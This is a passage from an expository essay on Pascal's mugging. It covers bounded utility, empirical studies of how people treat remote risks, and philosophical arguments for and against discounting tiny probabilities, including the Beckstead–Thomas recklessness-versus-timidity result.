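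Yudkowsky found this unsatisfying. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original credence had been a mistake, instead of multiplying it by a billion. The mugger in his dialogue argues that if such a sight would persuade Yudkowsky, consistency requires him to give the promise a much higher credence already. Yudkowsky answers that he has to see the evidence, not merely imagine it. He admits that this is logically inconsistent, but argues that a mind with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply. He tentatively accepted the combined penalty because he knew of nothing better, but described the problem as wide open.

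*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favorable to the general approach. It describes extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing him. But it also says that someone who penalizes large utilities may still take some long-shot gambles, and that later evidence could outweigh the penalty.

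### A limit on how bad anything can be

The victim can also keep her credences unchanged and limit how bad she considers the harm. If her utility function is bounded, no outcome can be worse than a fixed limit, however many people die. She can then believe the dark-energy equations and also believe the mugger when the sky opens.

Suppose, for example, that she counts N deaths as a fraction N / (N + 10 billion) of the worst possible loss. If she values each of the first few deaths at 10 million dollars, the worst possible loss is 10^17 dollars. She should then pay the mugger five dollars only if paying lowers the risk by more than 5 × 10^-17, whether he threatens 3^^^^3 people or any larger number. If paying lowers the risk by 10^-15, it avoids an expected loss of 100 dollars, so she should still pay. The limit stops the mugger from winning just by naming a bigger number, but she still has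 to estimate a very small probability.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" that limits the product of probability and utility instead. An agent's limit may change as she learns more, so no amount of value is permanently too large for her to believe in. Another commenter asked how high the limit should be. If it is worth 20 happy years, a mugger can take everything except what she needs to avoid starving, but if it is much lower, she won't bother to save for retirement.

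*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that limiting utility alone leaves an agent open to mugging if the limit is very high, while an agent with a low limit may reach it. The paper imagines an immortal being that lives for a million years, reaches its maximum utility and then starves, because nothing it could do would change its utility any further.

The formula above avoids this extreme, since every additional death makes the outcome slightly worse, but the differences become very small as the total grows. An increase from 10^15 deaths to 10^16 is nine quadrillion more deaths, yet under the formula this is no worse than 90,000 deaths when nobody else has died. The value of saving one person also depends on how many people have died elsewhere. If 10^15 people had already died in distant galaxies, one more death on Earth would count for only a ten-billionth of what it otherwise would, so someone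 deciding how much to sacrifice to save a drowning child would first need to know how many people had died in those galaxies.

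## Do people ignore remote possibilities, and what does that show?

People ignore remote possibilities every day, but an appeal to that habit could apply to either of the two the victim faces, the threat or the reversed threat. So it may not help a victim who feels that she shouldn't need a theory of credences or utilities to turn away a man with an absurd story.

The fact that people ignore remote possibilities can be used to argue either for paying the mugger or for refusing. A woman facing an armed robber doesn't stop to consider that he might shoot only the people who hand over their wallets. If she may ignore this reversed threat in the street, the argument goes, she may also ignore it when the threat comes from outside the Matrix. Nothing then cancels the original threat, and paying looks rational if the threatened harm is large enough. But she also does nothing about countless other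 remote dangers, which is a reason to ignore the original threat too and refuse to pay.

If remoteness alone were a good reason to ignore a possibility, she could ignore both threats and keep her five dollars. Anyone who thinks she should ignore only the reversed threat has to point to a difference between them other than remoteness.

### The robber who shoots only people who pay

There is such a difference in the street robbery. If the victim had also given the reversed threat a credence of 1 in 10,000, handing over her 100 dollars would have avoided an expected loss of 39,900 dollars instead of 40,000, so she should still have paid. Refusing would have been as good as paying only if her credence in the reversed threat had been 3.99%, against 4% for the threat itself. Robbers gain so little by shooting people who cooperate that she can be confident the right credence is far lower, without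 calculating it.

In the earlier example, where the mugger wanted one dollar and the victim's credence in the threat was 10^-15, the reversed threat changes her decision only if her credence in it is at least 99.999% of that. The corresponding figure for the robbery is 99.75%, so the two credences have to be very close in both cases. She has good evidence that they are far apart for robbers, but no comparable evidence about operators from outside the Matrix. If she thinks the threat and its reverse are equally likely, paying avoids no expected loss, but ignoring the reverse makes it seem to avoid a loss of 100,000 dollars. Her habit of ignoring the reverse in ordinary robberies gives her no reason to ignore it here, where it would change her decision.

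People can reasonably ignore the chance that a precaution will backfire, even when the danger it guards against is itself remote. A driver can set aside the worry that her seat belt will trap her in a burning car, because belts save far more people than they trap. She can't dismiss the worry just because such accidents are rare, since a crash in which the belt saves her life is also very unlikely on any one trip.

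People also stop ignoring the dangers of complying when they have a reason to think about them, as Baltimore's mayor did when he doubted that a ransom would recover the city's files. In the story of the two muggers in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one man has a homemade pistol and the other has a friend who may be a sniper. Each wants ten dollars, and the victim has only a 20-dollar bill. If he pays them both, he can't take the bus and has to walk home at night through a bad part of town, where he might be robbed again. A sensible victim would take that risk into account, even though it comes from paying.

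### Floods, crashes and a finite reservoir of concern

Yudkowsky wondered whether his reluctance to pay came from dropping "sufficiently small probabilities from consideration entirely". People do seem to do this with some everyday dangers. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American motorists wore seat belts, even though most knew that belts worked. They estimated that a person's chance of a fatal accident on any one trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. A danger that small may not seem worth the effort of buckling up. They also noted that people routinely ignore the possibility that an elevator will fall, a dam will burst or a television will explode.

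Homeowners often treat natural disasters in the same way. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. About half of them had insurance against the relevant disaster. Many of the others weren't relying on federal aid, because they expected none. Some had weighed the risk and declined to insure, but many residents had little idea how likely a disaster was, or didn't know that they could buy insurance. If people didn't know they could buy insurance, their lack of it doesn't show that they thought the danger was too small to matter.

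Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty by telling people the probabilities. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) had people play a computerized farming game in which their earnings determined their pay. The game lasted about five hours, and players could insure against five natural hazards. The rarest had a probability of 0.2% and would cost 247,500 dollars, enough to lose the farm. The most common had a probability of 25% and would cost 1,980 dollars. Every hazard had the same expected loss, 495 dollars, and insuring against each one cost 500 dollars.

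In one experiment, 73% of players insured against the most common hazard, but only about a third insured against the rarest. A second experiment, which used imaginary urns of red and blue balls, found the same preference. Under standard economic theory, people who dislike risk should instead be keenest to insure against the loss that would ruin them.

Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations for why players declined insurance against the rare hazard. One was that people ignore a danger when its probability falls below some threshold. The other was that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a small chance of a huge loss seems less bad than a large chance of a small one. A player who feels losses this way takes the rare hazard fully into account and still declines the insurance, so the purchases alone don't show that anybody treated a 0.2% chance as zero.

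Later experiments also cast doubt on the preference itself. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000), gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, with the premium equal to the expected loss. He expressed probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand instead of as balls in an urn, and used money instead of points. The students preferred to insure against rare, large losses.

| Probability of loss | Insured in the farming game (Slovic and colleagues) | Preferred insurance (Theil) |
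|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59.0% |
| 1% | 45% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 52% | 41.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 36.8% |
| 25% | 73% | 28.2% |

Theil compared the answers of 491 people across his own experiment and two earlier ones, and concluded that people in the original experiment preferred to insure against small, likely losses because of its unusual design. He may be right, but his comparison can't establish this. Only the original experiment used points and only his own used losses per thousand, so the effect of each format can't be separated from the effects of whatever else was different about that experiment, including the country and the instructions.

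Laury, McInnes and Swarthout also contradicted the original finding in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (2009). They kept the expected loss and the ratio of the premium to that loss constant, and their subjects bought more insurance against less likely losses. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (2019), Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and then asked each of them to make 12 insurance choices. They tested 17 standard models of risky choice, and all predicted the choices poorly, often less accurately than random guesses. Insurance choices alone are an unreliable guide to how much weight someone gives to small probabilities.

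### Some people pay nothing and others pay too much

Averages can also hide very different responses. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had subjects bid real money for insurance against a loss of four dollars, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, where the expected loss was four cents, some subjects bid nothing and others bid much more than four cents.

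McClelland and colleagues found the same split when they raised the loss to 40 dollars, and it persisted through 50 rounds. This makes it less likely that the split arose only because some subjects didn't care about such small stakes. The researchers compared the split with behavior outside the laboratory, where people seem either to dismiss unlikely dangers or to worry about them too much.

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually choose between gambles, allows for people either ignoring remote possibilities or giving them too much weight. People first simplify a gamble, and may round its probabilities and discard outcomes that seem extremely unlikely. They then evaluate what remains, and tend to give small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory would. A one-in-1,000 danger may therefore be discarded in the first stage or overweighted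 in the second. The theory doesn't give a fixed probability at which one response changes to the other.

A vague probability seems to make people less inclined to dismiss a danger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, some known exactly to the subjects and others ambiguous. Many subjects would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer subjects offered nothing, and the rest offered more. The mugger's threat also lacks an exact probability, so if this result carries over to such threats, people may be more likely to take his seriously than an equally improbable danger with known odds.

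These experiments also use much larger probabilities than the victim's. Her credence of 10^-15 is a trillion times smaller than the 0.1% that Theil used. How people respond to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing money is weak evidence of how they would respond at her credence, and even weaker evidence of whether they would be right.

### A pill that kills one person in a billion

One survey used a far smaller probability, and many people didn't ignore it. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses the survey, which Olivier Chanel ran in 1998 and again in 2009. He asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and say whether they would swallow one for 220,000 dollars. In 1998, about half refused.

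According to Blasco and Chichilnisky, economists had usually valued a life at between 1.7 and 7 million dollars. Even at 7 million, the expected loss from taking the pill is less than one cent. If people weighed money and life by multiplying their values by probabilities, a person who refused the pill would have to value her life at more than 220 trillion dollars. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that a strong aversion to risk could explain some of these refusals without such a high valuation.

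But some people said they would refuse regardless of the probability, and standard expected utility theory can't explain this. As the number of harmless pills grows, the expected utility of taking one approaches the utility of being alive and 220,000 dollars richer, so at some point it must exceed the utility of being alive without the money.

Blasco and Chichilnisky therefore add a term that doesn't shrink as the deadly pill becomes rarer. Let l be the value of the person's life, r the payment and p the probability of picking the deadly pill. The person values the deal at

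λ × [p × r + (1 − p) × (l + r)] + (1 − λ) × r,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the person. The expression in square brackets is the ordinary expected value. The last term gives a fixed weight to the fatal outcome, in which only the payment remains. Suppose a life is worth 3 million dollars and p is practically zero. With λ at 0.95, the deal is worth about 3.07 million dollars, so the person takes a pill. With λ at 0.9 it is worth 2.92 million, less than the life alone, and she refuses however many harmless pills there are.

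A victim who chose in this way would not be bound to pay every mugger who threatened her life. Refusing leaves her death possible, but because of the reversed threat, so does paying. The fixed term therefore counts equally against both acts, apart from the few dollars that paying costs, and she has to decide by the ordinary probabilities.

The choice was hypothetical, and some people may have refused the pill because they distrusted the offer or doubted that anyone could guarantee one deadly pill in a billion. Even so, people treat cars very differently. By the seat-belt paper's estimate, a car trip was nearly 300 times as dangerous as the pill, and people made about 800 trips a year without being paid 220,000 dollars for any of them. Perhaps they ignored the danger of driving because nobody mentioned it when they got into the car. The question about the pill, like the mugger's demand, draws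 attention to death.

### Ignoring a danger without thinking it impossible

Familiarity may also help people ignore the danger of driving. Slovic and colleagues argued that each safe trip rewards drivers who didn't wear a seat belt and gives those who did no benefit for the effort. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues pointed out a related pattern in 2004. People who read a description of a gamble often give its rare outcomes too much weight, but people who learn about it by trying it repeatedly tend to choose as if those outcomes mattered too little. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. If an option has a 1% chance of going badly each time, somebody who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it go badly.

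The victim has never seen anyone die because a stranger claiming powers from outside the Matrix was refused five dollars. This may explain why the threat's probability feels like zero, but she should expect to have seen no such deaths whether the right credence is one in a million or 10^-15.

Some evidence suggests that people who ignore a danger still think it possible. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such flood is

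1 − 0.99^25 = 22%.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that taking this longer view made people in laboratory experiments more willing to buy insurance. If a person had really given the flood a credence of zero each year, her credence for 25 years would also have been zero, and the longer view would have given her no reason to buy.

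The seat-belt researchers tried the same approach with 79 people, most of them students. One group read the risks of a single trip, and the other read the risks of 40,000 trips, roughly the number in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, a driver had about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people (about 10%) expected the information to change how often they wore a belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often.

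This test measured intentions, not behavior, and the groups also read different advice. The single-trip statistics came with a statement that belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime statistics with a statement that they were important, so the statistics alone may not explain the difference between the groups. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, call it an open question whether the effect of presenting risks over a longer period lasts. But the people who changed their minds had presumably thought all along that crashes happen, and just hadn't considered the danger large enough to act on.

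Adding up the chances over many encounters does less to support the mugger's argument. Even if the victim expected to meet 40,000 muggers, each with an independent 10^-15 chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one was genuine would be only about 4 in 100 billion. The mugger's argument depends on the size of the harm, and ordinary car trips don't raise the same difficulty, however many a person takes.

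### What limited attention can justify

People have good reasons not to examine every danger. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that limits on time, energy and attention leave people with a "finite reservoir of concern". Someone who investigated every elevator, dam and television before going near it would have little time for anything else. It is sensible to ignore dangers with probabilities near zero. A person who does this will occasionally be wrong but will usually live better than someone who tries to consider every danger.

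This justifies a habit of not attending to remote possibilities, but it doesn't imply that they are impossible. A person who ignores the risk of an elevator falling can consistently believe that elevators sometimes fall, and she should get out if she hears a cable snap. She can also rely on other people to pay attention for her. A motorist thinks about one trip, but safety officials think about millions, over which a small increase in seat belt use is certain to save lives. The motorist and the official can agree on the probability of a crash and still reasonably differ about whether it deserves their time.

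Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show how ignoring a rare danger might be consistent with maximizing expected utility. In their model, finding out the true probability of a rare event has a cost, which may be implicit, such as time or effort. This cost acts as a threshold that can stop people from buying insurance even at a good price. Suppose a homeowner thinks a certain disaster has at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying her 300,000-dollar house, so her expected loss is at most 30 cents. If finding out more would take an hour that she values at 20 dollars, she should spend the hour on something else.

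But the same reasoning doesn't justify ignoring the mugger, because the threshold depends on the harm as well as its probability. With the earlier figures, the expected loss from his threat is 100,000 dollars if she leaves out the reversed threat, which would be worth many hours of thought. She could answer that she can't calculate the expected loss from every strange possibility, so she needs a quick way to decide which ones to consider, and a low probability is the most practical sign that one isn't worth the effort.

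That seems a reasonable defense of not looking for such threats, and it explains why a person may type QWERTYUIOP without first investigating who runs the universe. The defense is weaker once the mugger has stated his threat and she has worked out what it implies, because she has already given it the attention that the habit was supposed to save. She may still be right to refuse, but her reason can no longer be that she doesn't have time to think about it.

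A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* gave a different reason for ignoring such threats. If he acted on them, he argued, anyone could control him by making "a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers", and once others learned this, he would have no acceptable outcomes left. This problem comes from being known to give in, and it would remain even if he had unlimited time to think.

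## Can it be rational to treat a small probability as zero?

A victim who has already thought the mugger's threat through can't cite limited time and attention as a reason to ignore it. Some philosophers think she may ignore it anyway because, on their view, a person may leave very small probabilities out of her decisions even if she has unlimited time to consider them.

### A rule with a threshold

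In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". He was responding to the St. Petersburg game, whose expected prize is infinite even though hardly anybody would pay 100 dollars to play. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes a version in which the player wins 2^n dollars if a coin first lands heads on flip n, so each possible n adds one dollar to the expected prize.

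The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. With this threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 13 dollars, because the chance of a first head is 1 in 8,192 on the thirteenth flip and 1 in 16,384 on the fourteenth. Condorcet preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768. By his figures, this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody worried about that difference.

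Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that people making decisions are allowed, but not required, to treat small enough probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they should. He named the practice "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli and suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 51 times in a row.

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, a person assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen. She scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility. Suppose the mugger's victim uses a threshold of 10^-10. Her credence in his threat is 10^-15, so she ignores it, and she ignores the reversed threat for the same reason. The only consequence of paying left to consider is losing the money, so she should refuse to pay even one dollar,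 whatever harm he names. She doesn't have to show that the threat and its reverse are equally likely.

The rule leaves her credence at 10^-15 and changes only how she uses it. This avoids the trouble with a credence of exactly zero, because her credence can still climb to about 1 in 1,000 if the buildings in the street rise, and the threat then counts in full. In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) warn that leaving such theories out of Bayes' theorem itself can seriously distort the results.

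The usual practical argument for maximizing expected utility is that it does best in the long run, since the average result of many gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. Kosonen tests this argument with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would create an enormous number of happy planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal accepts all 20 million tosses because the prize is so large. But the chance that even one lands heads is less than one in a googolplex, so his policy almost certainly brings a billion years of agony and no happy planets. The long-run argument is therefore a reason to refuse the tosses. It doesn't support paying the mugger either, since a victim who met a mugger every day of her life would almost certainly never meet a genuine one.

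Another defense of expected utility theory derives it from axioms about rational preference. Several objections to discounting start from principles of this kind.

### Cutting a danger into slices

Suppose a dam above a village has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting this year. Divide the year into 100 million equal moments, each about a third of a second long. The dam's chance of bursting in any one moment is then 10^-11, which is below the threshold of 10^-10. If the villagers treat each moment as a separate outcome, they will ignore every one of them, and so ignore the entire 1-in-1,000 risk.

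Hiller and Hasan's mugger divided a risk in the same way, but their Pascal could answer that he never ignored a possibility merely because it was improbable. Someone who discounts small probabilities can't give that answer. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that the dangers she ignores depend on how she describes the world.

One repair Kosonen considers is to count equally good outcomes as one. If the flood is equally bad whenever it comes, all 100 million moments make up a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which the villagers should take seriously. But if each extra moment of life is worth a little to them, a flood that comes a third of a second later is slightly less bad, so every moment is a separate outcome again.

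*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version, called tail discounting, but doesn't endorse it. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. She ignores the worst ones only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and does the same with the best ones. She still uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. For the villagers, the worst outcomes are the earliest floods, so they may ignore floods in roughly the first ten moments, or three seconds, but the risk of later floods still counts.

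Tail discounting still lets the mugger's victim refuse, because the deaths of 3^^^^3 people are at the worst end of her ranking of outcomes and their probability is well below the threshold.

### Choosing an option that is never better

Discounting can also favor an option that might turn out worse than its rival and can't turn out better. If a free lottery ticket's chance of winning a million dollars is below the threshold, the ticket is worth exactly nothing under naive discounting, so a person has no reason to accept it. Barrington makes the similar point that a person will be indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one is far more likely or its outcome far worse.

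Monton proposes to fix this by adding dominance reasoning, which favors an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Used as a tiebreaker, it leads her to take the free ticket. But Kosonen shows that tiebreakers aren't enough. The following example uses a threshold of 3% to keep the numbers readable.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
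| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is better in state 2 and the same everywhere else. The 100-dollar prize has a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B, so naive discounting ignores it in both. A's remaining outcomes have a total probability of 99%, including a 50% chance of 10 dollars, so A is worth 5.05 dollars. B's have a total probability of 98%, including a 49% chance of 10 dollars, so B is worth 5 dollars. A is worth more, so the tiebreaker doesn't apply. Raising the prize in state 2 from 10 dollars to 100 lowered B's value because she ignores the larger prize.

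Tail discounting avoids these violations, but it leaves people open to a money pump. Kosonen uses lottery tickets to construct one against a related view, and it also works against tail discounting. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 10^-10 holds a ticket that pays 10 million dollars if she has guessed at least five of seven numbers. The probability of that is one in a million. Another ticket pays 10^15 dollars if she has guessed all seven. Given that she has at least five, the chance that she has all seven is 1 in 100,000, so the overall chance that the second ticket pays is 10^-11, and she ignores it.

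However, if she learns that she has at least five right, the other ticket's chance will be far above her threshold, and she will swap. She can foresee this, and by her present standards the swap would replace a ticket worth ten dollars with a worthless one. So she will pay a dollar today to make sure that nobody offers her the swap, even though she could get the same result for free by keeping the ticket she already holds.

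She could escape by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Kosonen considers several such policies and still thinks money pumps may be among the hardest problems for discounting. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, even with a threshold that varies with context, either leads people to chase some tiny chances of vast prizes or gives them circular preferences.

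These are serious problems for a general theory of choice, but they should worry the mugger's victim less, because she faces a single demand and nobody is selling her lottery tickets.

### Where should the threshold go?

Monton thinks that each person may choose a threshold, within reason, but the victim's decision can depend on which one she chooses. Her credence of 10^-15 is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but about twice Monton's, so if she used his, she would have to take the mugger seriously. Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence is 10^-16, could still refuse under Monton's threshold.

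Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can strengthen the mugger's case if the threshold falls between the probability of the threat and that of its reverse. Suppose the victim's credence is 1.01 × 10^-10 in the threat and 0.99 × 10^-10 in the reversed threat. If she counts both, the difference in risk is 2 × 10^-12. With a threshold of 10^-10, she ignores only the reversed threat, and the difference becomes 1.01 × 10^-10, about 50 times as large.

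Wherever the threshold is, probabilities just above it still lead to strange choices. If utility has no upper limit, a person with Monton's threshold should give up any certain benefit for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough one, but ignore a slightly smaller chance of the same thing. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften this problem, but it wouldn't make giving up the certain benefit any more sensible.

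*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, offers a less arbitrary way to set the threshold. It distinguishes known chances, such as the 1-in-38 chance of a particular number on a fair roulette wheel, from credences that reflect doubt about what the world is like. Most credences mix the two. For example, a player in an unfamiliar casino might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land on black every time. Her credence in red should then be about 24%, half of the fair wheel's 47%. When a credence is very small and mostly reflects such doubt, the evidence usually can't distinguish it from other very small credences. The article argues that people then sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero.

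This suits the mugger's victim, who can't tell 10^-15 from 10^-20, and it still lets her take account of coin-flip outcomes whose probabilities she can calculate. But being unable to tell two probabilities apart isn't by itself a reason to replace both with zero. She could instead round 10^-20 up to 10^-15, and for a threatened harm of 10^20 dollars, the expected loss would then be 100,000 dollars rather than zero.

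### Many small risks

Small probabilities can add up to a large one. Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that people who ignore them will accept too much danger for too little reward and pass up long shots worth taking. Rethink Priorities describes a case in which an asteroid is approaching and each of a billion missiles has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone who could launch a missile ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches one, even though launching them all would have a 63% chance of deflecting the asteroid.

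Smith and Monton answered Isaacs by saying that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. People who did so would save the Earth from the asteroid, but Kosonen notes the odd result that whether someone should launch a missile would depend on how many other people have missiles, even people far away whom she can't influence.

Judging choices together could also help the mugger. Suppose 10 billion people each meet a mugger once, and each threat has an independent 10^-15 chance of being genuine. The chance that at least one is genuine is about 10^-5, far above a threshold of 10^-10. The victim can reply that the threats aren't independent, because if nobody outside the Matrix exists, all of them are empty. If the threats are either all genuine or all empty, the chance that any is genuine stays at 10^-15. This reply seems right, but it depends on her knowing how the remote possibilities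 are connected.

### The devil's tickets

Refusing to discount small probabilities also has a drawback. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

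Each swap seems like an improvement, but the whole series seems disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept something unpleasant here. It must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that having it with that probability is better than having the certain one.
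- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a benefit, however large, can make up for a very slight drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** sometimes A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

The proof assumes that a theory is neither timid nor non-transitive, and shows that it must be reckless:

1. Take any certain benefit x and any probability p above zero.
2. Lower the probability of the benefit slightly. Since the theory isn't timid, some larger benefit more than makes up for this.
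3. Repeat the step. A finite number of slight reductions brings the probability from 1 down to p.
4. Each prospect is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. A benefit y with probability p is therefore better than x for certain, which is recklessness.

A person who discounts small probabilities is timid. If her threshold is 10^-10 and her utility has no limit, she is timid only at the threshold. She accepts the devil's first 23,014 swaps and refuses the next one. By then she has given up a certain year of life for a chance of about one in 10 billion of a much longer one, yet she turns down ten times as many years because the chance would fall by another 0.1%.

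The argument also works for harms. Someone who is reckless about harms would choose many years of certain suffering over a tiny chance of sufficiently many more years. A mugger could therefore demand far more than five dollars from her.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue directly against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer alters it so that whenever it would have saved 1,000 lives, it now saves 10,000, except for a 1% failure rate, and in a failure it saves 999. This seems clearly better. Each further change keeps the failure rate at 1%, multiplies the number of lives saved in a success by ten, and reduces the number saved in a failure by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and saves nobody in a failure. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first, but a timid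 theory may deny this.

With the threshold at 10^-10, a person who discounts would approve of the changes to this machine. But suppose the original machine's chance of saving 1,000 lives had been just above the threshold. After the first change, the chance of saving 10,000 would be just below it, so she would reject even that change. She would reject it even though, if the machine worked at all, the change would probably save 9,000 more lives, with only a small risk of losing the original 1,000.

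### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney tries to permit refusing the mugger without setting a probability threshold. He thinks most people regard accepting a long shot like the mugger's offer as optional rather than irrational, and he wants a theory consistent with that view. His rule, stochastic dominance, compares how likely each option is to reach each level of value. The rule seems too weak to guide everyday choices until one includes the person's uncertainty about everything else.

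One of his examples is a young woman investing for retirement who cares about her total wealth at 65 and doesn't know what her other assets will be worth by then. Suppose someone offers her a fair coin toss that wins three dollars or loses one. In isolation, the toss doesn't dominate refusing, because she might end up a dollar poorer. But suppose she has a target for her total wealth, such as 500,000 dollars. Winning gets her to the target if she would otherwise have fallen short by up to three dollars, and losing makes her miss it if she would otherwise have cleared it by less than one dollar. If her other wealth is about equally likely to be any amount near the target, the toss is three times as likely to help as to hurt. If it helps more than it hurts at every target, the toss dominates refusing, and she should accept it.

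A minute chance of averting a vast harm doesn't gain in the same way, so the rule lets the mugger's victim either pay or refuse. This explains the difference between ordinary gambles and the mugger's without a sudden jump at a probability of 10^-10, but where the line falls depends on the victim's uncertainty about matters unrelated to the mugger.

Hayden Wilkinson used this kind of uncertainty to defend the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism is nearly the same as recklessness about benefits. Suppose a donor must choose between a modest certain benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one, and doesn't know how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the tiny chance dominates, so she should choose it. But opponents of fanaticism hold that the certain benefit would be better if she knew the amount of happiness, whatever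 it was. She would then know in advance that learning the amount would change her mind.

Tarsney's rule makes this conflict milder because it never forbids the long shot. But it still requires the donor to take the long shot before she reads the book and allows her to decline it afterwards, whatever she learns.

Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* responds to Wilkinson's argument and to one by Beckstead and Thomas. Beckstead and Thomas object that on a timid theory, the best choice here can depend on what exists in galaxies that nobody here can affect. Their argument relies on separability, the principle that such places should make no difference to the choice. Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism.

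St. Petersburg games show the problem with separability. Let W be the prize in one game, and flip another fair coin. If it lands heads, let X be 2 and Y be 2W. If it lands tails, let X be 2W and Y be 2. X, Y and W each offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so each is as good as the others. Now suppose that people here receive X and people in a distant galaxy receive Y. By separability, giving W to both groups instead should be just as good. But

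X + Y = 2W + 2,

which is always two more than W + W. An option that is certain to be better would have to be equally good.

Wilkinson's argument relies on a different principle, that a person shouldn't prefer one option now if she wouldn't prefer it after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer was. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent St. Petersburg tickets, and the first pays an extra dollar. The first is better, since it offers the same chances plus a dollar. But once she learns what the first ticket has won, she would rather have the second, because any prize the first wins is finite and the second's expected prize is infinite.

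Restricted versions of both principles avoid these examples, and when combined with some stronger assumptions, they again support fanaticism. Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange. The failure of separability doesn't fully excuse discounting because, as Kosonen notes, discounting violates separability even when, unlike in X and Y, distant events are independent of events here.

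Someone who accepts fanaticism doesn't automatically have to pay the mugger. She must act on tiny differences in risk when the stakes are high enough, but she first has to know whether the threat is more or less likely than its reverse.

### Far-fetched rather than improbable

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers that cost only pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer but accept the second, even if they had the same expected value. A threshold below which probabilities are treated as zero can't explain this difference if the magic and the snow are about equally improbable.

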